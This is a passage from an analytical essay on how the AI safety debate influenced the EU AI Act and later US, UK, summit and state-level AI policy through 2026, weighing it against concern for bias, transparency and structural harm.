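ChatGPT came out in November 2022, six months after the French proposal, so it can't explain why governments first considered such rules, but it helps explain why the Parliament went so much further. Members of the Parliament were still working on their position after the Council had finished its own, and Kutterer thinks the delay let them take account of the new systems. They also heard from critics of the kind Deepak P. admires. In 2023 the AI Now Institute published a report in which more than 50 signatories argued that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and "must not be exempt". One of their reasons was that developers might violate people's privacy when collecting training data, and rules on later uses of a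 model couldn't undo that.

The safety debate had a clearer influence on the upper tier. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Kutterer traces the idea of a computing threshold to AI governance researchers, and notes that a prominent paper of July 2023 had suggested 10^26 as a sign of potentially dangerous capabilities. The negotiators took up the idea late. A recital in the political agreement also refers to weapons development, cyberattacks and models that might copy themselves, which were all topics at Bletchley. Kutterer thinks the debate about existential risk probably played a part, along with the pressure to finish and the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which already placed extra duties on the largest online platforms.

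AI safety therefore did help shape the Act. This did not weaken the 2021 draft's treatment of structural harm, because the new chapter added duties without removing the older ones. But the Act does less about structural harm than the Parliament's version of June 2023, which would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, with help from independent experts. In the final law, only developers in the upper tier have to assess and reduce risks in this way. The others mainly have to document their models, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

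The definition of systemic risk may narrow the duties further. The version in Article 55's online annotation includes harm to fundamental rights, but the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. OpenAI's list of risks for GPT-4 included bias, and Kutterer observed that most of the listed risks had already appeared in smaller models. She asks whether the law would exclude them for that reason. The answer isn't obvious, because the recital does mention discriminatory content. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible legal category without resolving the uncertainty.

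This is by far the best evidence that regulators' attention moved from ordinary discrimination towards frontier dangers, but it doesn't show that people worried about AI safety wanted the change. According to TIME, the Commission proposed two tiers because the Council thought the Parliament's rules were too broad. France, Germany and Italy then opposed even that, and on 19 November the Commission retreated to a non-binding code for the most powerful models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists warning of extreme risks, was among those who objected to weaker rules. The Parliament held out for binding duties and got them. Still, the idea of "frontier" models gave governments that wanted lighter rules an obvious place to draw the line, and I think that counts somewhat against the safety camp.

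Companies lobbied hard for those lighter rules. Cédric O, a former French minister who advised and part-owned the AI company Mistral, helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives objected to the Parliament's text. Aleph Alpha, Mistral's German counterpart, opposed any regulation of the underlying models. The large American firms did too, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), the group accuses them of calling for regulation in public while they "fiercely resisted" it in private. It also found that 66% of Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–22.

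This lobbying counts against the idea that safety rules suit big companies, though the smaller firms did make a version of that argument. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told TIME that regulating applications instead of models was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", and Germany's economy minister worried that very large companies would find the rules easier to follow. But the American firms had little reason to fight binding rules if they expected those rules to protect them from competitors.

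Deepak P. would have found more support in the chapter's approach to transparency. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) reviewed each requirement and found that most were disclosures to governments or to companies building on the models. Only the summary of training data had to be public. He had made the same complaint about the lack of public disclosure in the US executive order.

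### Safety as administration

Writing about American policy in November 2023, Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, accepted that politicians could include harm to workers and minorities under "safe AI". He was more worried that they would respond with standards, audits and reporting requirements, without addressing the surveillance and weak bargaining power that make some AI profitable.

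His precedent comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's book *The First Civil Right*. In the 1940s the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made "lawful" violence by the state more legitimate. Policy moved from ending violence to modernising the police, and many reformers could only ask whether officers had followed fair procedures. Chen thinks campaigners against harmful AI could similarly end up checking whether a company has completed its risk assessment, even though they object to the system's purpose.

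Much of the AI Act fits this description. A company that meets the requirements can sell software for monitoring workers, however much the workers dislike it. But the Act was already like this in April 2021, so the events of 2023 came too late to have caused it. Kutterer explains that the Act's structure follows European product-safety law, which focuses on the manufacturer. If a concern with safety made the Act administrative, it was the older concern with products such as machinery and toys. The Act also bans some practices, such as emotion recognition at work, and an audit can't make those legal. Chen's history is a warning by analogy, and it doesn't show whether campaigners would have won more by talking about justice or power.

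### Does worry about safety crowd out other worries?

Deepak P. assumes that attention is limited, so more attention to safety means less to structural harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 3,000, half of them British, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

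Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its immediate harms, such as bias, or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style wouldn't differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

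The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the second study, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The larger third study found no such effect.

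This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias, but weaker evidence about legislators. A survey respondent can give every risk a high rating, while negotiators have limited time and must often give up one provision to get another. The final talks on the AI Act lasted more than 36 hours and had to settle both the rules for foundation models and the limits on police facial recognition. If the Parliament used bargaining power on foundation models that it needed for facial recognition, safety could have displaced other concerns even if no negotiator cared less about them.

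## What governments and companies did with AI safety after the surge

Deepak P. wrote in early 2024, when the AI Act was nearly finished and governments were still setting up safety institutes. He made few explicit predictions, but his argument implies that governments would keep promoting safety because it suited them, that rules based on safety would neglect transparency and structural harm, and that safety would cost large companies little.

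### Governments drop the word

The leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024 still listed "safe" first, ahead of "innovative" and "inclusive", but this emphasis on safety didn't last. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later he signed a new one, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend or rewrite any that hindered American "global AI dominance". It also called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

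The new order named two memoranda for revision. One, M-24-10, had required federal agencies to check AI systems that affect people's rights for discrimination, and to notify people when such a system led to a decision against them. These requirements are close to what Deepak P. wanted for his rejected job applicant, though they covered only federal agencies. Biden's officials had written the memorandum under an order whose title began with "safe", so Deepak P.'s contrast between safety and fairness fits American policy in 2024 rather badly.

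The US AI Safety Institute lasted a few months longer. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would test models under voluntary agreements and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also be industry's main contact in government, and would resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The phrase "demonstrable risks" is close to Deepak P.'s idea of manifest harm. But Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the change as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. That reading implies that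 safety had supported accountability, the opposite of Deepak P.'s view.

The UK government kept its AI safety institute but changed its scope. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse. The press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security "from the start".

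These statements are hard to reconcile, because societal impacts had been one of the institute's four priorities for early evaluations in 2023. Either the work did change or the institute did little about that priority. If Hogarth was right about the institute's history, his account supports the charge of "hardly any visible effort" better than the evidence Deepak P. had found. But Hogarth was defending a rebranding at the time, and the institute had run at least one real test for bias.

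Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee that his department would deal with bias through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition. The competition had offered up to £400,000 when it opened in October 2023, while the institute grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, list "compartmentalized coexistence" among four ways of handling the tension between AI safety and AI ethics. The UK arrangement looks like an example of it.

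Critics of the change mostly wanted the old, broader institute back. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that it "no longer sees bias and discrimination as a priority concern". He added that it had previously committed to tackling such risks through the institute. Fearnley and Habli recount that in 2023 his organisation urged the government to define AI safety broadly and include harms such as discriminatory hiring algorithms. The government did broaden its definition, but narrowed it again after about fifteen months, reversing the concept creep that Fearnley and Habli describe. The broad definition has a weakness that its supporters hadn't discussed much, which is that when a safety institute is responsible for bias, a minister can drop the subject by redefining the institute.

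Kyle didn't limit the institute to crime and terrorism but also warned of risks "from the models themselves", so concern about losing control of AI remained after the change of name. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of frontier AI.

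### From Bletchley to Delhi

The summits changed in the same direction. France called its meeting of 10–11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and India called its meeting a year later the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than AI safety, the theme at Bletchley, as the Washington Examiner reported in *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. In his best-known line, included in the Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he said the future of AI wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

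More than 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, but the US and the UK refused. Inglesant (2025), in *Responsible AI*, notes that the statement's supporters had signed up to AI that is ethical and based on human rights, as well as safe and secure. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. So the two governments that had done most to start the safety surge in 2023 turned down a statement that combined safety with the values Deepak P. preferred.

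They did sign in Delhi, where the text required less of them. The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) has the support of 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It doesn't contain the words "safety", "fairness", "rights", "discrimination" or "transparency". It does contain "security", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. It also includes "social good", but the section with that heading is about getting more people to use AI, which isn't what Deepak P. means by the term.

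Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute dismissed the result as more generic voluntary promises. Companies announced two voluntary commitments, one to improve understanding of how people use AI and one on testing models in more languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* calls these the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Researchers could learn something from them about structural effects, such as changes in jobs, but the commitments don't require any company to act on what it learns.

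Deepak P. had noticed an early sign of this in the Global Partnership on AI's declaration of December 2023, also made in New Delhi. He wrote that it was more "pro-innovation" than the Bletchley declaration and seemed to accept that some compromises on safety might be necessary. He gave this little attention, but it anticipated the next two years better than his main argument did.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*.

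### What displaced fairness

The Trump administration cut fairness and safety provisions together when it cancelled Biden's whole order. If safety had displaced fairness, governments should have cut their work on fairness while their work on safety grew. The administration also attacked fairness directly, without appealing to safety. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also recommended research into making AI systems easier to interpret and control, which are standard topics in AI safety. Officials evidently found some AI safety research useful, even though they disliked the name.

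Inglesant gives a better account of the cause. He shares Deepak P.'s view of the harms, and thinks the more urgent danger is an AI system that "works as intended" but has foreseeable bad consequences. But he blames competition between states and between companies, which he compares to a steamroller going over responsible innovation. His evidence includes the UK's plan to be an "AI maker", a proposal to Congress for a "Manhattan Project" for AI as capable as humans, and OpenAI's partnership with the weapons company Anduril. He wrote in February 2025, and the later Delhi declaration fits his account well.

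Still, while competition pushed bias and discrimination off the agenda in both countries, weapons, hacking and crime stayed on it. Deepak P. was wrong to think that governments were committed to safety, but he was right about which harms they would take seriously.

In June 2026 the American government returned to testing models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, directed agencies to design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with selected partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*,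 called this a drastic change. That fairly describes the politics, but the order covers far fewer harms than Biden's did.

It is also less open than Biden's order, which hadn't satisfied Deepak P. either. Developers don't have to share anything under it, and the threshold is secret. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August 2026 but still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, check the tests. This would make the testing more reliable, but it wouldn't make it public.

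### What the new laws make companies disclose

Legislators in Europe and some American states kept regulating. Because their laws create actual duties, they are a better test of whether safety rules neglect structural harm.

The European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, the developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code mentions discrimination and privacy only as examples of further risks to consider, and developers have considerable freedom to conclude that these aren't "systemic". This is the ranking of harms that Deepak P. expected. Manipulation is a partial exception, since people often can't tell that a system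 is manipulating them.

Changes to the rest of the Act widened the gap. The duties on high-risk systems, including recruitment software, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify EU technology law, and the resulting amendments, adopted in July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027. The applicant's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it may be of little use to her before then. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the EU brought in its frontier safety rules before the applicant's protections. But the Commission's reasons for the delay, late technical standards and the burden on European business, had little to do with AI safety.

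California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an ambitious safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Inglesant reports that Newsom's reasons included the bill's narrow focus on very large models. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same focus but requires less. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a hiring tool that discriminated against a million women would not count. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

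In 2024, Colorado passed the kind of law Deepak P. would have preferred. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and to give people the main reasons for a decision against them. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, but people can still ask why a system contributed to a decision against them.

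Here too the pressure came from opponents of regulation. Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'* reported that the 2025 action plan proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules, even though the Senate had just voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed a further order, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) describes as addressing federal preemption of state AI laws. The order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name and claimed that it might force models to produce false results.

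The table compares these laws by Deepak P.'s three kinds of transparency.

| Law | Code and training data | Objectives | Reasons for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Public summary of training data; fuller documentation for regulators | For regulators, on request | None |
| EU rules on high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Technical documentation for regulators | For regulators | For the person affected, on request |
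| California's SB 53 | None | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | None | None |
| Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect | Summary of training data for companies using the system | The system's purpose, for the person affected | For the person affected |

The EU requires developers to document what a system "is designed to optimise for", which is almost exactly what Deepak P. asked for, but only officials can read it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide none of his three kinds of transparency. They require companies to disclose how they manage risk, a kind he didn't consider. These disclosures are at least partly public, and outside researchers can use them to check whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't help a rejected job applicant find out why she was turned down.

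The drivers for Deepak P's imaginary taxi app, Suber, may do better under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which is unrelated to the safety debate. It requires such apps to tell workers which factors their algorithms use and how much each one matters, and to explain important decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive won't raise Ravi's share of the fare, but Alex could find out how his ratings lost him the job. This supports the case for keeping AI safety narrow and leaving working conditions to labour law, though Colorado's example suggests that the other laws this approach relies on may not survive.

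### What safety costs the companies

Judging by the fines, American safety laws are cheap for large firms to break. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these companies, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

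However, the industry acted as if some of these laws could harm it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, had endorsed SB 53. By 2026, big technology companies were spending money on opposite sides, although Deepak P. treats them as a single interest.

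Rules that companies set for themselves can constrain them even less, because companies can change them. As Inglesant recounts, OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on military uses of its models early in 2024, and by October it was offering to work on national security. It argued that this would help democratic countries keep the lead in AI. Those restrictions weren't safety tests, but like the testing promises of 2023 and 2024, they had no legal force. Under the June 2026 order, developers can still decline to show the government a model before its release.
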